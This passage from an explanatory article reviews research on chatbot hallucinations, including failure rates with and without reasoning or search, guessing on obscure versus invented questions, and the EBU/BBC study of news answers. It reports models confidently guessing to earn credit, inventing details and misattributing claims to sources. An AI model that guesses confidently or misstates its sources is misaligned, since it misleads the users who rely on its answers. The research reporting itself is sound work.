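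Reasoning before answering also helped some models. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's failure rate was 46.4% with reasoning switched off, 28.8% on the lowest setting, 33.5% on the medium setting and 25.7% on the highest. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% on all its settings, and DeepSeek's reasoning and ordinary versions were about equally unreliable. One reason for the mixed results is that models write more when they reason more, and so make more claims that could be wrong. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 cited 920 different references on its highest setting, compared with 647 without reasoning.

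Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 a lot in law but made almost no difference in medicine, where its failure rate was 72.7% without reasoning and 74.0% with it. Search lowered the medical rate to 48.8% but did not help in law. This makes sense if a model can often work out how a legal rule applies but has to look up what a particular medical guideline recommends.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues asked another 350 short questions to find out when chatbots guess. Some were about real but obscure things, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording to ask about artworks and papers the researchers had made up.

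The chatbots often declined to answer questions about invented works but tended to guess about obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title is absent from the training text, so the model can detect that it has no information about the work. An obscure painting may appear there just enough for the model to produce an answer, but not enough for a correct one. A guess also has some chance of being correct, and Kalai and colleagues attribute confident errors to this incentive.

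A test that uses only invented names could therefore make a chatbot look more cautious than it is. Users are much more likely to ask about a real but minor artist, for whom the chatbot's uncertainty is harder to recognize. GPT-5.2 declined such questions considerably more often when it reasoned first, while the DeepSeek models declined them less often. The models also declined far more often in these short exchanges than in HalluHard's long answers, where they could easily have left out one detail.

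### Assistants answering questions about the news

HalluHard's questions came from researchers and language models. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) ran a test closer to everyday use in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages, then assessed more than 3,000 answers.

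Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Thirty-one percent had serious problems with sources, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of its sourcing.

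These categories don't correspond closely to the causes of error. An answer with a missing link may be entirely true, so the 31% includes answers that would mislead nobody about the news. The accuracy problems are more serious, and they had different causes. ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope months after his death, an error that newer sources would have corrected if the assistant had found and used them. When an assistant attributes a claim to a broadcaster that never reported it, a better source would not help, because the error comes from how the assistant used the source.

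The study did not test the assistants without search, so it can't show whether searching made their answers better or worse. Its 45% is also hard to compare with HalluHard's 30%, because the journalists counted every answer with at least one serious fault, while HalluHard mostly judged individual claims. If an answer makes six claims and each independently has a 10% chance of a serious fault, 47% of such answers will have at least one.

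Developers can also draw test questions from real complaints. The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers performance in cases that users had flagged. Such cases can show whether a new model repeats known mistakes, but they can't give an error rate for ordinary conversations, and they leave out errors that users didn't notice.
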